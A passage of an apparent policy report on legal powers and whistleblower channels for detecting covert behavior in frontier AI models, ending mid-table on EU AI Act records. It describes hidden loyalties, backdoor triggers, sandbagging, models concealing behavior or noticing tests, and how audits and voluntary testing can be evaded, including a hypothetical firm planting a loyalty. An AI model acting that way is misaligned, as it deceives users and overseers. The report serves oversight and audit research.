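# Compulsory information powers and whistleblower channels in frontier AI oversight

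## What covert model behavior is and why voluntary oversight can miss it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A few companies develop them and hold nearly all the detailed knowledge of how they trained each model and how it behaves. Governments learn about the models mostly from what developers choose to show them, such as published safety reports, private briefings, and early access for public testing bodies.

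A compulsory information power is a legal power to obtain documents, access, testimony or entry without the developer's consent, with a penalty for refusing or giving false information. The best-known example is the subpoena, a binding order to produce documents or to testify, and the EU's AI Act contains newer powers written for AI. Employees and other insiders can also report concerns through a reporting channel, which is a designated route inside a company or to an authority. Whistleblower laws protect some of the people who use these channels.

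Compulsory information powers and whistleblower channels matter most when observing a model's behavior reveals nothing wrong. Covert model behavior is a tendency of an AI model that does not show up in ordinary use or testing, whether or not its developer knows about it. For example, a model might give sound legal advice to everyone except the opponents of one company. A tester who did not pose as one of those opponents would see only sound advice.

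### Unintended behavior and hidden loyalty

Covert behavior can arise without anyone intending it, or someone can train it into a model deliberately. Both are possible because of how developers train models. A developer first trains a model to predict text in an enormous body of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any document in almost any voice, but has no consistent manner of its own. In later stages, called post-training, the developer shapes how the model behaves. Staff choose examples of good answers, set practice tasks and decide how to score the model's attempts, and the training software adjusts the model toward whatever scored well. A fairly small group makes these choices, which affect every conversation the model later has with the public.

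The model learns what earned high scores, which may differ from what the staff meant to reward, so it can pick up a tendency that nobody at the company chose or knows about. The same training stages would also let a few people with the right access add a tendency on purpose without most of their colleagues knowing. A hidden loyalty is a covert behavior deliberately trained into a model so that it favors a particular person or group. The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* uses nearly the same definition, in which the model advances a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. Its examples of such an actor include a hostile state and an executive at an AI company. The political worry behind this work is that a small group could use AI systems to seize power. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties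 differ from other schemer motivations?* treats deliberately inserting a loyalty as one route to such an AI-enabled coup.

The two cases can look alike from outside. In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering some contested political questions. They could see this because Grok displayed its searches. xAI acknowledged the behavior and, as *a research agenda for secret loyalties* recounts, described it as an unintended result of the model's knowledge of who had made it. That explanation is plausible, but outsiders had little to check it against beyond the model's visible output and xAI's word.

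Measurement from outside has the same difficulty. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compares how models respond to news stories about their own makers' controversies and about those of other companies. xAI's models scored 0.15 on a scale where 1 would mean entirely favorable responses about the maker and entirely unfavorable ones about everyone else. The paper gives several reasons why a model might reflect its maker's views. Some are innocent, such as companies training models to earn good ratings from users. Others are less so, since a company may shape a model's views to serve its own interests. An investigator could treat such a score as a reason to look further, but would need training records or a witness to find out whether anyone intended the bias.

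How far an investigator can rely on the company also depends on this distinction. A cooperative developer wants covert behavior found, and will search its records and lend its experts to find it. A suspected developer may itself be the source of the behavior, so the people who answer the investigator's questions may include those with the most to hide, or may take instructions from them. A developer whose model has a hidden loyalty may still be cooperative. If a single engineer planted the loyalty without the leadership's knowledge, the leadership would probably want it removed as much as a regulator would. Officials often cannot tell at the start which kind of developer they face.

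### Voluntary testing in the United States and Britain

As of December 2026, government testing of frontier models in both countries depends on voluntary agreements with developers. The main American testing body is a small center inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026, the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that built on earlier partnerships it had renegotiated (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do without them.

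*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported in November that the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent leader and was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that center officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

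A second American arrangement is the voluntary framework that President Trump told agencies to design in June 2026, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Developers can use it to give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists criticized this overlap in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The White House finalized the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News in *White House framework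 for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. As Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all of this. It creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump described it as morally binding. In early December the companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

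Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in November 2023, has more money and a longer public record, but its legal basis is no stronger. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2025) described its testing as a "voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" that had covered more than 30 models. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models reached the public, but note that it cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on the labs' goodwill.

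Companies can refuse voluntary testing. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies would not let the institute test new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. In August, Narayan had defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation, as eWeek reported in *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in British oversight in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), including the lack of statutory powers for model access, independent verification of safety claims, and protection for whistleblowers.

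These arrangements have advantages when the developer is cooperative. The company can share an unfinished model early and let its engineers talk with the testers, with less fear that a frank remark will be used in enforcement. Testers get versions of the model that customers never see, and the company wants to fix any flaws they find. Compulsion might well make these exchanges slower and more guarded, which is a fair argument for keeping voluntary testing even where stronger powers exist.

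Most of this is reversed when the developer itself is under suspicion. The developer chooses which copy of the model testers receive, how deeply they may examine it, and which records they see. It can decline a request or leave the arrangement without legal penalty. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly lie to an agency about a material fact, but a company that stays silent on a subject nobody has raised generally hasn't lied. The choice of tests is also a weakness, because American testing concentrates on national security capabilities, meaning what a model could do in cyberattacks or weapons development. A model could do well on all of these tests and still have a hidden loyalty to someone. The accord's auditors may look more widely, since the accord also covers the monitoring of alignment (whether a model acts as intended), but they are hired by the company they audit.

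### Where the evidence lies

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, goes some way beyond voluntary disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as combining trust in companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence with powers for government bodies to verify what the companies claim. Verification depends on access to the evidence. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends that developers auditing for secret loyalties, one kind of covert behavior, scrutinize the models, the training data and the training code. An outside investigator would also want to question the people who did the work, and to see the data and code where the company keeps them as well as in the copies it supplies.

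| Place | What an investigator might find there | Legal power that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Training plans, data inventories, test reports, internal messages | Requests for information under Article 91 of the EU AI Act; subpoenas; state disclosure laws |
| The model | The behavior itself, in the model's answers or its internal activity | The AI Office's power to obtain access to a model and evaluate it |
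| Premises and computer systems | Original training files, code, run logs, saved copies of the model | Unannounced inspection |
| People | Who ordered the work, who did it, who noticed something odd | Subpoenas for testimony; protected reporting channels |

The AI Office in the table is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. In an unannounced inspection, officials enter a company's premises or access its systems without notice. Competition authorities have long used such inspections against cartels.

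The most important source of evidence depends on the case. If nobody at the company knows of the behavior, its documents may be complete and honest but still useless, and witnesses can say little. The model is then the main evidence, and experiments on finding hidden behaviors suggest that success depends heavily on how much access the examiner is given. If the model has a hidden loyalty, at least one person knows about it, and the training probably left traces in the company's systems. An investigator then has more evidence to find, but someone has a motive to conceal or destroy it.

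### A hypothetical case

Suppose a San Francisco company called Bellwater develops a general-purpose model. Bellwater trained the model with more than 10^26 computing operations, so the company is a frontier developer under SB 53. It also sells the model in the EU, which makes it a provider under the AI Act. American and European officials use the model to draft briefings and compare policy options.

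Bellwater's chief executive, its head of research and two senior engineers have had the model trained to favor the company's leadership when it advises officials. If an official asks about a rule that would bind Bellwater, or a contract the company is bidding for, the advice leans toward what the leadership wants. The facts in the answer are accurate, but the order of the options and the omission of some risks favor the leadership. Other users get balanced answers.

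Nobody else at the company knows everything that happened, but two employees each know part of it. A data engineer saw that a late training run used a restricted dataset with no entry in the company's data inventory. A tester found the model's advice on a mock procurement question oddly one-sided and filed a report, which one of the two senior engineers closed as noise. The board, the safety team and the lawyers who deal with regulators know nothing about it, so the safety reports that Bellwater publishes are written in good faith but are wrong.

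Several records exist, although the loyalty does not appear in any official company document. The restricted dataset and the code for the late run are on Bellwater's servers, along with a log containing the name of the engineer who started the run. The company still has a copy of the model from before that run, without the loyalty. The tester's report is still in the system where staff track problems. The four discussed their purpose only in person and in a messaging app that deletes messages after a week, but one of the engineers kept screenshots on a personal phone.

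Bellwater could join every voluntary program described above at little risk. The Commerce Department's center would test the model for dangerous capabilities and might find none worrying. The leadership could give the center the earlier saved copy, and the center could not easily tell without the training records. An outside auditor would probably start from the controls the company described and the staff it put forward. If anyone began asking how the model advises officials, Bellwater could let the agreement lapse. It would not need to tell the data engineer or the tester that an evaluation had taken place.

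## What an examiner must see to find a hidden behavior

How much a legal power can reveal about a model depends on the access it gives examiners and what they can do with it. Researchers measure what examiners can do by training a known behavior into a model and asking people who don't know what the behavior is to find it. They call the exercise an auditing game and the altered model a model organism.

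With black-box access, an examiner can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, though the kinds of input allowed vary. Anyone can type questions into the chat window of a released model, so an authority needs no special power for that. A developer can also let an examiner write the first words of the model's answer, or submit raw text without the markers that separate the user's words from the model's.

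White-box access lets an examiner inspect a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, and its internal activity, the further numbers it computes layer by layer as it processes text. This access sometimes comes with the training data and records, which support different methods. An examiner may also get training access, which lets them train the model a little more and watch how it changes. A developer can offer training access through a remote service without handing over the weights.

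Many covert behaviors have a trigger, a circumstance in which they appear. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The researchers then add training examples in which the question opens with "Quartz ledger" and the model agrees with the user's mistake. Afterwards, the model follows the wrong suggestion nearly every time the phrase appears, but its accuracy on other questions stays at about 88%, so an ordinary accuracy test can't distinguish it from an unaltered model. In the Bellwater case, the trigger is a situation in which an official asks about something that affects the company, rather than a specific phrase.

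### The first auditing game

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, and then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams with different levels of access investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

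According to Lamerton and Roger (2026) in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, examiners could recover the model's hidden objective by interpreting its internal activity, but asking the model about it directly worked 0% of the time under realistic conditions. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* instead describes the success of direct questioning as mixed.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore gave the same model to an AI investigator with tools for chatting, searching the training data and reading internal activity. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixed on an early idea. When the researchers ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. The key tools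 were those that read internal activity and one that searched the training data by meaning rather than exact wording. In one run the investigator suspected from internal activity that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. The researchers had also used this game while developing the investigator, so the figures may overstate its ability.

### Structured questioning

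An examiner with black-box access lists situations where a behavior might appear, writes several versions of a prompt for each, and reads the answers for a pattern. Indirect techniques can help when the model's answers deny any hidden behavior. The examiner can write the start of an answer and let the model finish it, have the model write the user's side of a conversation, or give it a fragment of a document to continue. These techniques can bring out material from training that the model does not produce in ordinary answers.

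AuditBench tests these techniques on 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues built them from Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights are public, by giving each model one of 14 behaviors and training it not to admit to that behavior. One of the behaviors is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which is fairly close to what Bellwater's leadership did. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per run and succeeded if any was right, which is a generous standard.

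The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and did no better with the indirect techniques when unaided. When a second AI model wrote large and varied batches of prompts for it, its success rate rose to 51.6% with answers given a prepared opening, 53.2% with simulated user messages and 58.0% with raw text continuation.

Some of the test models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely noticed this in chat. When it had the models write the user's messages, some of those messages came from users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how the models treated staff of different companies. This way, it found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. A model that treated officials differently might reveal its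 trigger in the same way.

Most of the average gains, though, came from models that had learned their behavior by reading documents about it. The hardest models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against admitting their behavior. On those, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a test model talks about its planted bias and how often black-box audits catch it, so some of the success in these experiments probably comes from test models that often talk about their planted behavior.

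To test whether examiners could find hidden loyalties, Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme and harmful acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views in that direction. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it and in very few others. The examiners tried each of five questioning techniques 30 times on each model. They found nothing when they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what triggered it. Once they knew whom the loyalty served, they succeeded in 0% to 17% of attempts, depending on the technique and the model.

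An investigator at Bellwater would probably think of the company's own leaders early and so start from the better of these positions. A loyalty to an undisclosed investor or a foreign state would be much harder to guess.

Questioning works far better on a model that does not conceal its behavior. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless versions. A human auditor classified all five correctly within two hours, working from about 2,100 automatically generated conversations. The automated auditor alone caught only one saboteur. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but they were lost in its overall summary among many examples of ordinary erratic behavior.

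### Reading internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier for a model's internal activity. The examiner collects two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as honest and deceptive answers, and records the activity each produces. A short calculation finds the pattern that best separates the two sets, and the examiner checks for that pattern while the model answers new questions. The examiner needs white-box access, or a developer willing to run the probe for them.

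In 2024, researchers trained "sleeper agent" models, which misbehave when a particular cue appears. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that probes later detected the coming misbehavior with a score above 99%, where 50% is chance. Some of those probes used general examples that did not contain the cue. The result may not carry over to other families of models, according to the paper.

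A probe measures only the pattern its maker chose. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model in which a short Latin phrase causes a switch from English to French. Probes for language classified the model's internal activity as English through the middle and later layers, even though that activity already carried the trigger signal in a form the probes did not measure.

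Learned features let an examiner search more widely. They usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a smaller second network that learns to break the model's internal activity into thousands of separate components. Many of these correspond to a recognizable topic, so the examiner can run ordinary prompts and see which topics come up unexpectedly. One AuditBench model gave answers skeptical of AI regulation whenever a user mentioned specific legislation. The investigator found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with learned features, which had pointed it toward AI governance. With the best questioning tools, it found the behavior in 15 of 16.

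That pattern held across AuditBench. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of easier models, made little difference on another, and slightly lowered it on models trained more strongly not to admit their behavior. The investigator often had the evidence but failed to use it. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A skilled human might do better with the same output.

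*A research agenda for secret loyalties* describes a further difficulty in finding a hidden loyalty. A model that knows a lot about its maker's chief executive will show internal activity about that person whether or not it favors them. The examiner would have to compare that activity with the model's activity about similar people at other companies.

Once an examiner suspects a particular trigger, the model's internal activity can help confirm it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with triggers that made them switch languages. Turning off selected internal features suppressed the switch, and turning on features associated with the trigger caused the switch even when the trigger was absent, mainly for French.

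Scanners can also search for a trigger automatically. One from Microsoft prompts a model to leak training examples it has memorized, then checks whether any of them changes the model's outputs and internal activity in a way that suggests a trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, it caught 36 of 41 models that had been altered to give a fixed response, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. The scanner works only if the model has memorized the planted examples, and the largest model tested had 14 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model is likely to have.

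### Comparing a model with another version

An examiner who has two versions of a model can look for what changed between them. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the same ordinary web text through a model before and after a late stage of training and averaged the difference in its internal activity. They found the words closest to this difference, then added an exaggerated version of it back into the model to see what it would write. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the closest words included "stocks" and "investments". With the exaggerated difference added, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista with a line about high-growth shares.

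An AI investigator with this information identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 test models. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even though it could ask ten times as many questions. The method also worked when the earlier version was saved before the model was trained to chat, so the examiner may not need the copy saved just before the suspicious run.

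The traces were strong because the training was narrow. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, none of the investigators still did well, and the broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left little or no readable trace. Bellwater saved a copy of its model before the late training run, and the restricted dataset was probably narrow, so this comparison might work there. The comparison would require the weights of both copies and some assurance that they are what the company says they are.

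An examiner who has no earlier version of the model can build a substitute. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, took a public model they assumed to be clean and trained it to reproduce the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learned the suspect's normal processing but had no examples of the hidden behavior to learn from. The researchers then ran both models on new prompts and looked for those on which the models differed most. Prompts close to the trigger stood out, as did the trigger itself, so an examiner can use them to narrow the search. The training takes about as much compute as a short round of post-training.

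One of their test models resembles Bellwater's. It leaned toward redistribution only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they looked. The ranking for this model scored 0.62, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores about 0.31. The improvement over chance was real, but it was the smallest among the four test models they had built themselves. The method also relies on the prompt set containing something near the trigger, and the researchers had added a few such groups by hand, reasoning that any large collection would include them.

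### Training the model further

Britain's AI Security Institute ran the most demanding of these games, which also produced the best evidence on false alarms. It dealt with sandbagging, which means performing below one's ability on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The other three were harmless, though two of them had odd habits such as double negatives or sudden changes of language.

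A second team of three or four people spent up to 160 person-hours on questioning and probes. It classified one of the five models correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three harmless models, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the sandbaggers. The probes had correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the odd habits also triggered them, and the team did not trust the probes. In an earlier trial with simpler models and 40 person-hours, black-box methods had mostly worked.

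The team then received 80 more hours and permission to train the models. It caught Cedar and cleared one harmless model, but lost confidence in its correct judgment of the other sandbagger and finished with two of five models correct. The training method worked better than that score suggests. Showing a sandbagging model a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance, but the team ran out of time to try this everywhere. Training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. In its summary of the game, the AI Security Institute noted that outside testers don't always have training access, and that the method may be infeasible for open-ended tasks where nobody can demonstrate a perfect answer. Policy advice to officials is one such task.

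In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) use further training in a way that could suit advice better. The examiner, who does not need to know the trigger, writes a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behavior and trains the model on them, allowing only 3–25% of its adjustable numbers to change. Under this restriction, a model learns the behavior readily if it already has it, and with difficulty otherwise.

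The researchers built five pairs of models that differed only in whether they had a hidden behavior. Ten questioning techniques, with 100 answers each, could not distinguish the models in any pair, but limited retraining distinguished them in all five. Limited retraining also worked on behaviors that nobody had planted on purpose. For example, Qwen3.6, a public model from Alibaba, sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. When retraining could change only 5% of the model's parameters, this behavior reached 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced. Two comparison behaviors, which an extensive search had not found in the model, reached 0%.

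An examiner who suspected Bellwater's model of favoring its makers could try this method without guessing that the favoritism appears only when the user is an official. The copy saved before the late run would be a natural comparison. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit, and an examiner can only use it to test for behavior they have already thought of.

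### Searching the training data

A planted behavior usually comes from examples planted in the training data, and these can be easier to recognize than their effects. The examiner has an AI model read samples of the data and rate how concerning each one is, then reads the highest-rated samples. If the examiner already has a suspicion, a search by meaning can collect every example about a given person or company, whatever their wording.

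Lamerton and Roger tried this on the training data for their loyal models. They drew 100 random samples from each dataset and had a small AI model rate them from 1 to 5. When planted conversations made up 12.5% of the data, five of the seven top-rated samples were planted. At about 6%, three of the five top-rated samples were planted, and at about 3%, one of three was. When black-box examiners didn't know whom the loyalty served, they had found nothing in these same models. One flagged conversation would be enough to start an inquiry, and would probably name the beneficiary.

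Installing the loyalty also required the full training set of about 60,000 conversations, while a simple trigger phrase with a fixed response worked after fewer than 1,000 examples. If that holds more generally, flexible loyalties should leave more evidence for an examiner to find than simple triggers do.

The main problem with sampling training data is that very few documents can plant a hidden behavior. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a trigger in models of up to 13 billion weights. If 250 such documents lie among a million, a random sample of 100 has about a 2.5% chance of including one, so the examiner would have to scan everything. Some planted data may also look innocent to a reader. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from, and they consider both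 data auditing and model auditing significantly underdeveloped.

The search also covers only the data the examiner receives. Bellwater's restricted dataset is missing from the company's inventory, so a search of everything on the inventory would find nothing wrong. An examiner could see from the training run's log that the inventory was incomplete. These experiments tested how well examiners read models and data. They did not test the use of run logs, problem reports or staff messages, which may be the most direct evidence of a deliberate loyalty.

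### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Suppose a behavior appears in one of every 10,000 conversations of the kind an examiner tries. The chance of missing it in *n* independent conversations is (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*, which is about 81% for the 2,100 conversations in Treutlein and colleagues' audit. The examiner would need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once, and would still have to recognize it. More conversations help only if they include the circumstances that trigger the behavior. If the trigger is an official asking about Bellwater and no test conversation involves one, the examiner will miss the behavior however many conversations they run.

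A clean result should be more reassuring when the method is better at detecting hidden behaviors that are present. Let *p* be the probability of a hidden behavior before the examination and *d* the method's detection rate, and assume that the method never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]. If *p* is 10%, a method that detects 58% of cases, like the best tool in AuditBench, lowers the probability to about 4.5%. A method that detects 17%, the best questioning result for hidden loyalties, lowers it only to about 8.4%, and one with a detection rate near zero leaves it almost unchanged.

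White-box methods have the same limitation, since a probe can miss a signal it does not measure. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested. In one conversation, the written reasoning of one of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models raised the question of whether a request was real or a test, and the model behaved well in that conversation.

A positive result can also mislead, because extreme prompts can draw partisan answers from a model with no loyalty training. When Lamerton and Roger's examiners knew both the trigger and the politician, the smallest model produced loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations before it had received any such training. The researchers dealt with this by substituting other politicians' names. In one such test, the loyal model responded to the true beneficiary in 18% of attempts and to the others in 4–8%. An authority accusing a developer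 would want a similar comparison on file, such as the same procurement question with a rival's name in place of Bellwater's.

### How closely test models resemble a real case

In some respects the test models are too easy to examine. Researchers usually add the behavior in a short, narrow round of training at the end, which leaves the traces that Minder and colleagues could read. A behavior that grew gradually during months of varied training would be more diffuse. Most test models are also much smaller than frontier models, and the examiners usually know that at least one model has a hidden behavior. Every AuditBench model had a planted behavior, so the benchmark's success rates don't measure false alarms.

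The tests may be too hard in other respects. The people who made the British institute's models were trying to mislead the examiners, and Taylor and colleagues think that accidental behaviors may be easier to detect, because a model might reason about them in writing. Real investigators could take months, and might have documents and witnesses to suggest where to look. AI investigators are also improving. AuditBench used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and later models would probably use the same tools better.

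Some of the evidence comes from models that nobody had altered for an experiment. Bricken and colleagues' automated auditors found unexpected behavior in Claude 4, including a tendency to drift into spiritual themes. Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) first found the fabricated code runs in Qwen through a large automated search for revealing prompts, and Kane and colleagues then showed that limited retraining could reveal the same behavior. Neither behavior was a deliberate loyalty, and the detection rates for loyalties all come from planted ones. Lamerton and Roger's planted loyalty makes the model urge people toward violence, which is much cruder than giving advice that leaves out a few risks.

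The table shows what each level of access has revealed. The percentages come from different test models, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Access | What the examiner can do | What experiments have found | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, ordinary chat | Ask questions and stage situations | 35.5% of AuditBench runs; all three overt saboteurs in the audit by Treutlein and colleagues, with a human reviewer | Misses behavior with a rare or unguessed trigger |
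| Black-box, with control of the prompt format | Start the model's answers, simulate users, continue raw text | Up to 58.0% in AuditBench; for hidden loyalties, 0% without the beneficiary's name and 0–17% with it (Lamerton and Roger) | Almost no gain over chat on the hardest models |
| White-box, one model | Use probes, learned features and trigger scanners | 36 of 41 simple triggers with no false alarms on 13 clean models; mixed results in AuditBench | Probes find only what they measure; output is hard to interpret |
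| White-box, with an earlier version | Compare internal activity before and after training | Broad training aim for 91% of test models, against 39% by chat (Minder and colleagues) | Traces fade when training is broad |
| White-box, with a public model for comparison | Train a copy and look for prompts where the two differ | Ranked trigger-related prompts well above chance (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Prompt set must include something near the trigger |
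| Training access | Retrain the model slightly and watch how it changes | Two of five models classified correctly, up from one (Taylor and colleagues); five pairs separated that questioning could not (Kane and colleagues) | Needs a suspected behavior or a known right answer; some false alarms |
| Training data | Rate samples automatically and search by meaning | Planted examples made up 5 of 7, 3 of 5 and 1 of 3 top-rated samples (Lamerton and Roger) | Covers only the data supplied; sampling misses small quantities |
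| Chat, internal activity and training data together | Form an idea from one source and check it in another | Hidden objective found in 13% of single AI investigations and 42% of pooled ones (Bricken and colleagues) | Tested on one model, which the researchers also used for development |
| Run logs and staff records | Trace who ran which training, on what data | Not tested in these experiments | Depends on the records being complete and genuine |

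## EU requests for documents and information

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can send a provider a request for information, which is a formal demand for documents or answers to questions. The Commission can use it to ask for run logs, problem reports and staff messages. It gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first requests on 24 August.

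### How a request works

The European Commission's *Article 91* page gives the consolidated wording as of 27 July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that month, amended other parts of the Act but not Article 91.

The Commission issues the request to the provider of a general-purpose model or the provider's representative, and the AI Office handles it. The Commission doesn't need to suspect a breach. It can ask for the documents that the Act obliges providers to keep, and for any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies.

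Before sending a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls its regular technical talks with providers "a first tool of choice" and keeps formal powers for cases where talks fall short. A dialogue saves everyone time when the developer is cooperative, but it gives a suspected developer early warning of what officials want to know. The AI Office can skip the dialogue if it chooses.

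The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 91 does not set a fixed number of days. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, requires officials to weigh the circumstances, the company's right to be heard and the need for speed when they set the deadline. A provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline, and the Commission then considers whether the delay would harm the investigation.

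The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also submit a reasoned request asking the Commission to demand information. The Commission decides whether to do so, and may agree if the panel needs the information for its own tasks, such as warning of risks across the EU. The panel might use this route to follow up a suspicious pattern in several companies' models before anyone alleges a breach.

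People with legal authority to represent the company must supply the answer. Lawyers may supply it for them, but the company remains fully responsible if the answer is false or incomplete. At Bellwater, the chief executive would probably be one of the authorized people, and the lawyers who prepare the reply know nothing about the loyalty. They could send a false answer in good faith, and Bellwater would still be liable.

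Article 91 applies only to the provider. It gives the Commission no power to question an engineer, or to demand records from a former employee or an outside data supplier. The Commission therefore probably can't use it to obtain the screenshots on the Bellwater engineer's personal phone. The article also doesn't provide for an order to preserve evidence, and a company that receives a request learns what officials are looking for before it has to hand anything over.

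### What a provider must already have on file

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the AI Office on request. The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out this duty and a general duty to cooperate with the Commission. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk, which roughly means their capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold that makes Bellwater a frontier developer in California.

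*Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must test the model adversarially and document the results, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting these duties. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, but Meta has not, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare. In the Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories commit to keeping their model documentation up to date. The safety chapter adds a Model Report. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, quotes the parts of it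 that concern a model's use and further development.

The table lists the records most likely to help in a search for covert behavior. Most come from the Act's list of minimum contents, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* reproduces.

| Record | Source of the duty | Possible use in finding covert behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods, key design choices and the reasons for them, and what the model is meant to optimize for | Annex XI | Shows what the company admits to having trained for |
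| Type, origin, selection and quantity of training data | Annex XI | May reveal a dataset with no stated purpose, or one that is missing |
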